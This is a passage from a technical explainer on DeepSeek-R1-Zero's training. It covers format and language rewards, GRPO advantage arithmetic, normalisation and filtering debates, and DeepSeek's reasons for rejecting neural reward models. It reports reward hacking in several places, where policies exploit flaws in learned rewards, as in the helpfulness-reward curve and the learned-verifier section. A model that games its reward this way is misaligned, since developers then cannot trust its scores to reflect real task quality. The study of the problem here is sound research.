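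The choice of training questions also mattered more with the R1 template, where scores stopped improving at a lower level if the questions covered a narrow range. With the Qwen-Math template, the model did best after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much easier than the test questions.

These results are a good reason to distrust large gains in replications that combine Qwen models with the R1 template, but they cast less doubt on R1-Zero's gains. R1-Zero's base model needed a template to answer reliably, and the R1 template helped, so the template probably did not lower its starting score of 15.6% on AIME 2024.

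### Training without a format reward

DeepSeek did not publish a comparison between R1-Zero and a run without the format reward. The best evidence of the reward's effect comes from other teams, which used smaller models and often different rules.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from ACECODER's) left out the format reward. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. The team trained ten base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems. Average scores on a set of mathematics tests rose by 9 to 22 points for all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3% to 55.2%.

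Zeng and colleagues also trained those two models with an enforced format, such as putting the answer in a box, and gave −1 to any response that broke it. Llama's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. They conclude that rigid format rules discourage exploration, because a weak base model often finds a correct solution but presents it in the wrong format.

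The explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which had little trouble with the format, and it applies only partly to DeepSeek's reward. Under the −1 rule, a correct answer in the wrong format scores less than a wrong answer in the right format, whereas DeepSeek's sum of accuracy and format rewards scores them equally. The rule in SimpleRL-Zoo also covered the presentation of the answer, while DeepSeek's format reward covered the think tags. DeepSeek's base model was also far larger than either model in the comparison. The experiment shows that a harsh format penalty can ruin a run, but it doesn't show that a mild bonus for tags would.

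Open-Reasoner-Zero is a closer comparison, because it used a template modelled on DeepSeek's and a base model that DeepSeek had also trained, Qwen2.5-32B. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing for format. Hu and colleagues were surprised that the base model often followed the layout anyway and quickly learned to do so more consistently. The finished model slightly outscored DeepSeek's version on AIME 2024 (reported in the previous section), MATH-500 (92.2% against 91.6%) and GPQA Diamond (55.5% against 55.0%).

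The differences suggest that a model of this size does not need the format reward, but they are too small to show that dropping it helped.

StepFun also reports that it needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step used 8,192 rollouts, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over about 1,200 steps, StepFun used about 9.8 million rollouts, more than the roughly five million in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. The lower step count is therefore not evidence that a simpler reward is more efficient.

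Two details of StepFun's setup made the format easier to learn. The template ended with the opening think tag, which R1-Zero had to write itself. More importantly, the grader took the answer from between the answer tags. A response without those tags could not earn the reward, so the accuracy check enforced part of the format.

*InftyThink+* (2026) makes the same point about a system that reasons in several rounds. A program splits each output into reasoning and a summary, and uses them to build the next prompt. If the format breaks, the process stops and the task usually fails, so the researchers consider a separate format reward largely redundant. They also worry that it would encourage the model to match the template instead of reasoning better.

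The argument does not fully apply to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's example of the format needed for checking math answers is a box around the final answer, and a model can produce that box without any think tags before it. DeepSeek therefore had reason to reward the tags separately if it wanted the model to use them reliably.

### Rewarding format alone

A small experiment in 2026 separated the two rewards completely. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 100 training problems from GSM8K. The model was prompted to solve each problem step by step and put its final answer inside answer tags.

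When the only reward was for using the tags, the model learned to use them but lost most of its ability to solve the problems. The share of outputs that used the tags rose from 0.438 to 0.967 within 20 steps and reached 1.000 by the end. Accuracy, measured by the last number in the output, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 over the same 20 steps and finished at 0.025.

The experiment also tested a reward for accuracy alone. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but the share of outputs with tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. This seems to be the opposite of StepFun's result, where the format improved without a format reward. The difference is probably due to the graders. StepFun's grader checked only the text inside the answer tags, while the grader in the small experiment accepted a correct answer anywhere in the output, so the model was not rewarded for using the tags.

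A third run combined the two rewards, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Accuracy rose to 0.325 and tag use to 0.838. The combination preserved most of the gain in accuracy, and the model also learned the layout, which is roughly what DeepSeek wanted from its two rewards.

The experiment used a tiny, already instruction-tuned model, and each result comes from a single run, so the exact numbers could easily change in a repeat. It also tested answer tags, whereas DeepSeek's format reward concerned think tags. The speed of the collapse is still informative. Following a format rule is much easier than solving a mathematics problem, and a model can do it perfectly without solving anything.

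### When the format reward makes a difference

In other settings, the value of a format reward depends on what the model can already do and what the surrounding software needs. *STVG-R1* (2026) trained a Qwen model to locate people in videos and found that removing the format reward left the training curves almost unchanged. The reward added little because the model already handled think and answer tags well.

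*RecThinker* (2026) found the opposite for a system that uses software tools to recommend products and films. The system performed worse without its format reward, which the researchers credit with preventing invalid outputs. That is plausible for a model that uses tools, since a program has to be able to read its requests. The accuracy reward still mattered more than the format reward.

The exact wording of the format rule can also affect how long a model's responses get. Tang and colleagues compared two format rewards on a 104-billion-parameter model. Responses grew uncontrollably under one without earning more reward, while the model learned to stop properly under the other. This is another reason why having DeepSeek's code would help.

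Format can also distort the measurement of progress. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K and tested them on the harder MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 0.13 under strict grading, which depended on the format, but by only 0.03 under lenient grading. Most of the gain on the harder problems came from presenting answers correctly. Other teams have found that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is random or depends only on format.

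Better formatting may explain some of R1-Zero's early progress on AIME, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss its scores. In the small experiments, models learned the format within a few dozen steps, whereas R1-Zero kept improving for thousands, so formatting is a poor explanation for the jump after step 8,200.

### Poor readability and mixed languages

The format reward put R1-Zero's reasoning in a predictable place but did not make it easy to read. DeepSeek reports that the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within the same piece of reasoning, and that its responses could lack markdown formatting to highlight the answer for users.

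Neither reward discouraged language mixing. A response that changed language halfway through still earned the format point if its tags were in place, and the accuracy point if its answer was right. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* suggests that the mixing came from the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English.

Other models have had worse problems. Mistral-7B, one of the ten in SimpleRL-Zoo, often produced incoherent text in several languages until it reached its length limit, even though its average score improved. Tang and colleagues also name poor readability as a fault of straightforward reinforcement learning on a base model. Their own model began to label its steps without being instructed to. They had added a stage that retrained it on its shortest correct solutions, with redundant passages removed,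 so both that stage and the model's size may have contributed to the improvement.

DeepSeek addressed R1's readability partly by changing the examples that training started from. It turned R1-Zero's outputs into training examples, filtering out repetitive and mixed-language ones and prompting DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek used their versions as examples for rewriting more. People then checked the results.

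It also added a third reward, for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The language consistency reward is the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so 900 words out of 1,000 gives a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. Unlike the tag check, it gives partial credit, so replacing a few stray words raises the reward slightly. Like the tag check, it doesn't measure whether the reasoning makes sense, so a page of nonsense entirely in English would still get a reward of 1 for an English question.

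DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. It trained the model with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but remained stable with it. Performance on AIME was about the same in both runs, but the model trained with the reward did slightly worse on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

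DeepSeek accepted this drop in performance because people prefer reasoning they can read, but it doesn't explain why the drop occurred. Mixing languages may sometimes help a model reason, or the extra reward may have competed with the one for correct answers. A small difference in one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model isn't enough to determine the cause, and it is weak evidence of how much R1-Zero's performance would have fallen.

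R1 also kept a format reward, even for general questions that DeepSeek scored with neural reward models. The additional measures did not completely solve the language problem. When DeepSeek released R1, it warned that the model was optimised for Chinese and English and might reason and respond in English to questions in other languages.

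## How the two scores become a training signal

Training adds each rollout's accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model, then converts this sum into an advantage for the rollout. The advantage determines how strongly training makes the rollout more or less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the formulas for the sum and the advantage:

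reward = accuracy reward + format reward

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. It is zero when they are all equal.

### Worked examples with 16 rollouts

The examples again assume that each reward is 1 or 0, so a rollout's total is 2, 1 or 0.

Suppose that, early in training, four rollouts are right and tagged, eight are wrong but tagged, and four are wrong and untagged. Their totals are 2, 1 and 0, and the mean is 1. Half the rollouts are one point from the mean and the rest are on it, so the average squared distance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.71. A right, tagged rollout therefore has an advantage of (2 − 1) ÷ 0.71, or about +1.41.

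The table shows this group and three others.

| Rollouts in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right and tagged, 8 wrong and tagged, 4 wrong and untagged | 1 | 0.71 | +1.41, 0 and −1.41 |
| 4 right and 12 wrong, all tagged | 1.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1 right and 15 wrong, all tagged | 1.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 and −0.26 |
| 16 with the same total | The shared total | 0 | 0 for all |

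When all the totals are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Training software treats the result as zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

A single success among 15 failures gets a very large advantage of +3.87. This helps the model learn from a rare correct solution, but a wrong answer that the grader accepted by mistake would get the same advantage.

### How format and accuracy interact

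If every rollout has tags, the format reward adds 1 to every total and to the mean, so it cancels out. In the group with four right answers and no missing tags, the advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the format reward.

The format reward therefore matters mainly early in training. Models learn a layout quickly, so the accuracy reward probably drove nearly all of R1-Zero's updates. The format reward would still discourage later formatting errors. If all 16 rollouts had correct answers but one lacked tags, that rollout would get an advantage of −3.87.

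Before the model has learned the layout, the format reward can produce a training signal even on questions where every rollout is wrong. If eight of sixteen wrong rollouts have the tags, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1. Training then makes the tagged rollouts more probable, including the mistakes in them.

Because the two rewards are added, training can also make a right answer less probable when it lacks tags. If a right, untagged rollout replaces a wrong, tagged one in the group with four right and 12 wrong answers, the new rollout's total is still 1, so its advantage is still −0.58. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct output can get a negative advantage when other rewards contribute to the total.

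In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) study combined rewards more broadly and point out that GRPO's scaling hides differences between groups. With two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout in the second pair satisfied both rewards. They propose scaling each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. In five training runs on a tool-calling task, this method led to higher scores than ordinary GRPO for both correctness and format.

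Even if the two scores were scaled separately, the right, untagged answer would still score lower than a wrong, tagged one. Five of the 16 answers in the altered group are right, so the untagged one gets +1.48 for accuracy. It is the only answer without tags, so it gets −3.87 for format, for a total of −2.39. A wrong, tagged answer gets a total of −0.42.

A better remedy is to award the format point only for correct answers. A correct rollout without tags then scores 1, and an incorrect rollout with tags scores 0. Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend this kind of condition when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because they found that a model often maximises the easier reward first, whatever the weights. The drawback is that a base model would get no credit for learning the format on questions it couldn't yet solve.

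### From advantages to an update

GRPO changes the model's parameters so as to increase the average, over all rollouts and questions, of this quantity:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The rollout's advantage |
| ρ (rho) | The rollout's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it |
| clip | An operation that replaces a number outside the given range with the nearest limit |
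| ε (epsilon) | The setting that fixes the width of that range |
| D | An estimate of how far the policy has moved from a reference model |
| β (beta) | The weight of the penalty for moving away, 0.001 for R1-Zero |

Without the clipping and the penalty, only ρA would remain. Training could increase it by making rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

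The ratio ρ starts at 1 but changes because DeepSeek used each round of sampling for several updates. It generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so the model had been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch.

Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability too far on the basis of old samples. Many developers set ε to 0.2, which gives a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good rollout is 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. The same applies to lowering a bad rollout's probability once it has fallen by 20%.

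DeepSeek doesn't give ε for R1-Zero, but it used a surprisingly high value of 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1. That sets the allowed range for the probability ratio at −9 to 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and the upper limit applies only after a probability has increased elevenfold. DeepSeek explains that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

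The term βD is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. DeepSeek estimates it as

D = r − log r − 1

where r is the rollout's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. If the two models agree, r is 1 and D is 0. If the current policy makes the rollout half as probable, r is 2 and D is about 0.31, which β reduces to 0.0003. That is tiny compared with typical advantages.

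DeepSeek loosened the constraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement without tying it to the original base model for the whole run. DeepSeek did this to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable, since a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

### Why every token gets the same credit

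GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it can separate useful steps from dead ends only over many rollouts. Across those rollouts, useful steps should appear more often in successful ones than in failed ones.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, can give different tokens different advantages. It trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward from a partial output. DeepSeek objected that this network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of compute to run. DeepSeek also thought the prediction was hard to learn for long reasoning, since the policy may later revise or contradict what it has already written.

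DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after tuning. The comparison supports choosing GRPO more for its simplicity and lower computing requirements than for better performance.

A rollout's length can also affect the credit each token gets. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so each token in a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty if the answer is long. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a rollout of 1,000. Liu and colleagues, who tested the templates discussed in the previous section, argue that this could explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not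 divide by length, and DeepSeek hasn't released the training code, so it is unclear whether their argument applies to R1-Zero.

### The objection to dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group mean.

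The effect is easiest to see in the total push towards the right answers for one question, which is the number of right rollouts times their advantage, divided by 16. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 1 and 0 this push equals the group's standard deviation. If the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, the push equals the standard deviation squared. The table applies their result to groups in which every rollout has tags.

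| Right answers out of 16 | Push with the division | Push without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A group split evenly between right and wrong answers has the most influence whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It counts about twice as much as a group with one right answer if GRPO divides, and about four times as much if it doesn't. The "difficulty bias" therefore means that dividing weakens the preference for medium questions, and GRPO still doesn't favour the hardest ones overall.

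Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Without the division, training directly optimizes the average success rate. The division gives more weight to questions the model rarely answers correctly, which may be worthwhile if the developer wants progress on hard problems, but it also gives more weight to questions the model has nearly mastered.

Bay and Yearick simulated the difference with 6,000 artificial questions, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that started out hardest was 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation isolates the arithmetic well, but improving on one question had no effect on the others, unlike in a language model.

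Experiments with real models show a more modest effect. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* as a way to adjust the step size to each question, taking smaller steps where the learning signal changes quickly. Dividing improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, especially in the middle of training, but they found no statistically distinguishable difference at seven billion. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) dropped both the division and the subtraction of the mean, using raw rewards of 1 and −1 as advantages. The best AIME 2024 score was about 38%, against 37% with the usual scaling, but it took 280 steps to reach instead of 140.

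The division may matter more when there are two rewards. In the tool-calling experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training with GRPO without the division improved correctness just as much but never reliably taught the format. None of these experiments used a model close to R1-Zero's size, so they give little reason to think that the division was responsible for DeepSeek's result or seriously harmed it.

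### Filtering out uniform groups

No choice of scaling can help when all 16 rewards are equal. If the model has probability p of solving a question and the format is constant, the chance of a uniform group is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance that all 16 sampled answers are wrong is negligible for a question the model solves half the time. It rises to 44% at a success rate of 5%, and to 85% at 1%.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which researchers had measured Llama-3.1-8B's success rate. With 16 rollouts per problem, about 32% of groups would be uniform. About 11% of the problems would produce no signal even with much larger groups, because the model had solved them in either all or none of 64 attempts.

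The proportion also changes during training, as the model masters more questions. In *DAPO* (2025), the open project with the integer-only questions described earlier, ByteDance and its partners observed that more and more groups were entirely correct, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the update and the updates became noisier.

Their solution, dynamic sampling, discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling other questions until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding it to a run that already had their other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. DeepSeek does not describe such a filter for R1-Zero.

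The extra sampling can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the cost of a stricter version that keeps trying the same question until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected number of attempts is

1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1

This comes to three attempts for a question with a 50% success rate, about 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%. A comparison by training steps understates this sampling if it counts only updates and not discarded rollouts.

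Filtering also changes the balance of the signal on hard questions. A correct rollout on a hard question almost always has wrong ones in its group, so the filter keeps that group. Most wrong rollouts come from groups with no correct answer, where every rollout has an advantage of zero. Filtering removes these groups, so every wrong rollout left in the batch has a negative advantage. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that dynamic sampling therefore strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones, and argues that this makes learning inefficient.

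*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) did not reproduce DAPO's gain. With eight rollouts per question, dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about 75 steps. The paper suggests that filtering may remove all the correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so this should not happen, and the poor result may come from a different implementation.

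### What later recipes kept

Developers still use GRPO, but many keep the group comparison and change other parts of the algorithm. DAPO kept the division by the standard deviation and dropped the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The penalty is also less useful when a fixed rule computes the reward. A neural reward model may become unreliable on outputs unlike its training data, but an answer matcher applies the same test however much the policy has changed.

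DAPO also raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, an update could raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 could rise all the way to 1. This made it hard for unusual choices to become common. DAPO's developers had reached only 30% on AIME 2024 in their first attempt with ordinary GRPO, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same base model. DeepSeek's much looser clipping may explain part of that gap, though raising the limit slightly added only two points in DAPO's tests.

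*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, combines ideas from both sets of critics. Its developers filter out uniform groups, refill the batch, and raise the upper clipping limit, as in DAPO. Like Liu and colleagues, they don't divide by the standard deviation. They also average over all tokens in a batch so that long rollouts don't get less weight per token.

Other researchers have kept more of the original method. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) describes a training run with eight rollouts per question that kept the KL penalty, at ten times R1-Zero's strength, and switched filtering off.

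DeepSeek has revised GRPO too. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues, it stopped dividing by the standard deviation for DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also describes a corrected estimate of the KL penalty and a rule for ignoring rollouts with negative advantages if the policy has changed too much since they were sampled. For DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models in separate domains, but only after supervised fine-tuning, and then merged their abilities into a single model.

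## Why DeepSeek left out neural reward models

GRPO works with any numerical score, so DeepSeek could have trained R1-Zero with a neural reward model, a network that learns from examples how to score outputs, as it had with earlier models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using one on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the score without getting better at the task. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

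### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole output. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that produces a single number. They often train it on pairs of outputs for the same question, one of them known to be better, and adjust the network to raise this probability:

probability that the better output wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

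Here d is the better output's score minus the worse one's. If the network gives the better output 2 and the worse one 0, the probability is 0.88. If it reverses these scores, the probability is 0.12 and training makes a larger correction.

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. For example, one problem in DeepSeek's data sample has the answer 12. A rollout might correctly reduce the sum to √(n⁴ + 289) and turn the condition into a product equal to 289, but then factor 289 as 17 × 17, which leads to n = 0. An outcome model should give the whole output a low score, while a process model should give the two correct steps high scores and the bad factoring a low one.

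When DeepSeek combined process models with GRPO in 2024, it scaled the step scores within each group. Each token's advantage was the sum of the scaled scores for its own step and all later steps. If the three steps above had scaled scores of 1, 0.5 and −1.5, their tokens would get advantages of 0, −1 and −1.5. The correct second step would be penalized, though less than the mistake in the third.

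Reward models of both kinds usually score an output without being given the correct answer. Some developers instead give the network a reference answer and have it check only whether the output agrees. Such a network, called a model-based verifier, has an easier task, closer to that of DeepSeek's answer matcher. Much of the later evidence on reward hacking in mathematics comes from these verifiers.

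### How DeepSeek's practice changed

DeepSeek moved from learned rewards to rules within a year.

| Published | Model | Reward for questions with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Learned reward models |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | A learned reward model trained on answer labels and test results |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Rules wherever they applied, and a learned model for free-form answers |
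| January 2025 | R1-Zero | Rules only |

DeepSeek introduced GRPO with DeepSeekMath, a seven-billion-parameter model. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained it with an outcome reward model. The labels for that reward model came from checking final answers, a rule that DeepSeek could have used directly as the reward. But it saw an advantage in graded scores, which let GRPO reinforce some outputs more strongly than others. The training raised DeepSeekMath's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. In a smaller experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step worked better than scoring only the outcome.

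DeepSeek already suspected that a fixed reward model might become inadequate as the policy changed. It tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data, and found that this helped, especially the first time. It also used a KL penalty 40 times as strong as R1-Zero's, which kept the policy closer to its starting point.

In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek compared a learned reward with a rule. They had about 40,000 mathematics and code questions, and every code question came with tests. The rule would give a program 1 for passing all its tests and 0 otherwise, as the company later did for R1-Zero. The team considered this signal noisy because some questions had only a few tests, which did not cover every case, so they trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores instead. On DeepSeek's internal sets of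 LeetCode programming problems, the learned reward clearly outperformed the raw test results, and the team used it in all later experiments.

DeepSeek had found a learned reward "more robust" than tests, which is in tension with its decision seven months later to reject learned rewards for R1-Zero as not robust enough. DeepSeek did not mention the earlier comparison in its stated reasons for that decision.

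Better tests could explain why the two positions differ. A network trained on thousands of correct and incorrect programs may spot a mistake that three or four weak tests miss, but it adds less when the tests are thorough. By the time of R1, DeepSeek had the filtered tests described earlier, although it may not have used them for R1-Zero. A longer training run also gives the policy more chances to exploit a network's weaknesses.

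DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with both rule-based rewards and a learned reward model. It used rules for mathematics and programming questions where it could, because it considered rules resistant to manipulation. The learned model checked whether free-form answers matched a reference answer, and it scored responses to tasks such as creative writing without a reference. DeepSeek trained this model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, hoping to reduce reward hacking.

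The DeepSeek-V3 and R1 projects overlapped, despite their separate publication dates. Some of V3's fine-tuning data came from an internal version of R1.

### The argument against learned rewards

DeepSeek states its case in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument depends on four claims:

- Large-scale reinforcement learning is likely to find flaws in the reward and reinforce outputs that exploit them.
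- Neural reward models have flaws of this kind.
- Rules have fewer of them.
- Developers can repair a neural reward model only by retraining it, which costs computing power and complicates training.

Flaws in a neural reward model are hard to avoid in a run as large as R1-Zero's. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 is a wrong answer that fools the reward model. A test on 2,000 outputs would have only an 18% chance of including such a case, so the developers would probably miss the flaw. R1-Zero's run included about 5.3 million rollouts, so the flaw would come up about 530 times even if its frequency never changed.

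If an output earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in a neural reward model, training would make similar outputs more likely, especially when the other outputs in its group scored poorly. R1-Zero's weak KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

A neural reward model gives a score to any text, even text unlike anything in its training data, and that score can be high for no good reason. An answer matcher is harder to fool this way because unusual text normally fails to match the reference answer. Rules can also be exploited, particularly when a program's tests are incomplete, but people can read a rule and correct it without collecting new training data.

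DeepSeek refused to use any neural reward model on reasoning tasks, but its objection does not extend to every such model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* names two robust defences against reward hacking: a rule-based reward, and a language model that compares the response with a known correct answer. DeepSeek considers the language model judge especially effective for answers of a phrase or a sentence, and much less suitable for long or open-ended writing.

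DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge while preparing R1. Given a question, a reference answer and a response, V3 classified the response as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek used these verdicts to choose some of the examples for supervised training. This tested the judge much less severely than using its verdicts as a reward would have, because the model producing the responses was not being trained over thousands of updates to produce whatever the judge accepted.

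### The objections to process models

DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts during R1's development and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned process model "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

Steps are harder to define for a model like R1-Zero than for one that writes short solutions, because R1-Zero's outputs include false starts, checks and second attempts. If R1-Zero abandons a failed approach and tries another, a process reward model has to score the failed attempt as either a bad step or a useful one. Penalising every wrong step could discourage the exploration that DeepSeek wanted to encourage.

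Labelling steps also takes a lot of work. DeepSeek says that automatic labels may be poor and that human labelling doesn't scale well. It noted in early 2024 that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of careful human judgments on mathematical steps, were wrong. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes attempts to avoid this work by learning step scores from final results. That approach still depends on an answer checker, and it can credit a bad step if the solution still reaches the right answer.

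The claim about reward hacking applies to learned rewards in general, and "inevitably" is too strong. DeepSeek cites a 2022 study in which Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

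The study became a standard reference because it measured the gap between a reward and the quality the reward was meant to represent. But its reward models scored whole responses for human preference, and it did not test process models that score mathematics step by step. It also found that larger reward models with more training data were more robust. The results support caution about training too long against a fixed reward model, but they don't show that every process model will fail before it becomes useful.

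DeepSeek had a related problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution. A learned value model guided the search by estimating how promising each partial solution was. DeepSeek struggled to train a value model that scored partial solutions accurately, so it could not keep improving the system through repeated rounds of search and training. This failure came from inaccurate scores rather than reward hacking, but it is further evidence that models of the time had trouble judging unfinished reasoning.

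DeepSeek says process reward models are good at choosing among several finished responses and at guiding a search. In its large-scale reinforcement learning experiments, however, it found their benefit too small to justify the extra computation. It has not published results from these experiments, so other researchers cannot judge how large the benefit was or whether a better process reward model would have changed the conclusion.

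### DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking

DeepSeek's one published curve of reward hacking comes from R1 and involves the helpfulness reward model, which DeepSeek built for general requests that rules could not check.

To train the reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses to the same request. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. This left 66,000 pairs, all from non-reasoning questions. The random order and similar lengths were meant to remove two well-known biases, towards responses in a particular position and towards longer responses.

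Over about 700 training steps, the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's score on Codeforces programming problems falls. The plot's Codeforces axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the drop is at most about eight percentage points.

DeepSeek interprets the curve as reward hacking, which may be correct, but the curve doesn't establish it. Training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at contest programming even if its everyday responses really did improve. To tell the difference, DeepSeek would have needed an independent measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings. If those ratings had fallen while the reward rose, that would be strong evidence of hacking.

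The example is also weak evidence of how a reward model for mathematics or code would have behaved. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on non-reasoning questions and, during R1's training, used it to score only the final summary. DeepSeek had not trained it to recognise a correct program, so its failure to protect programming ability is unsurprising.

In response, DeepSeek limited the model's use. The final reinforcement learning stage for R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Rules still scored the reasoning questions. Over the whole stage, accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench rose slightly, from 33.2% to 34.4%. A short period of training with learned rewards was therefore compatible with good programming results, at least when rules still rewarded correct reasoning.

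### A learned verifier that the policy exploited

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later provided better evidence about reasoning tasks. It compared rule-based and model-based verifiers, first on a fixed set of answers and then as rewards in reinforcement learning.

For the fixed test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each question. GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. To check these labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, including some from a science dataset, and their verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

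The researchers tested three rule-based checkers, including the Math-Verify grader described earlier, on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but their average recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was only 86%. Recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four datasets. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers.

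These results support DeepSeek's view that rules rarely reward a wrong answer, but they also show that rules reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues found that this problem grew as the models being checked became stronger. Stronger models solve more of the complicated questions, whose answers are harder to match.

A learned verifier can recover some of the rejected answers. The researchers built a hybrid in which Math-Verify checked every answer and a language model rechecked only those it rejected. They used this hybrid to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows the best results from each run, in percent.

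| Reward | Average on six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 41.0 | 0.3 |
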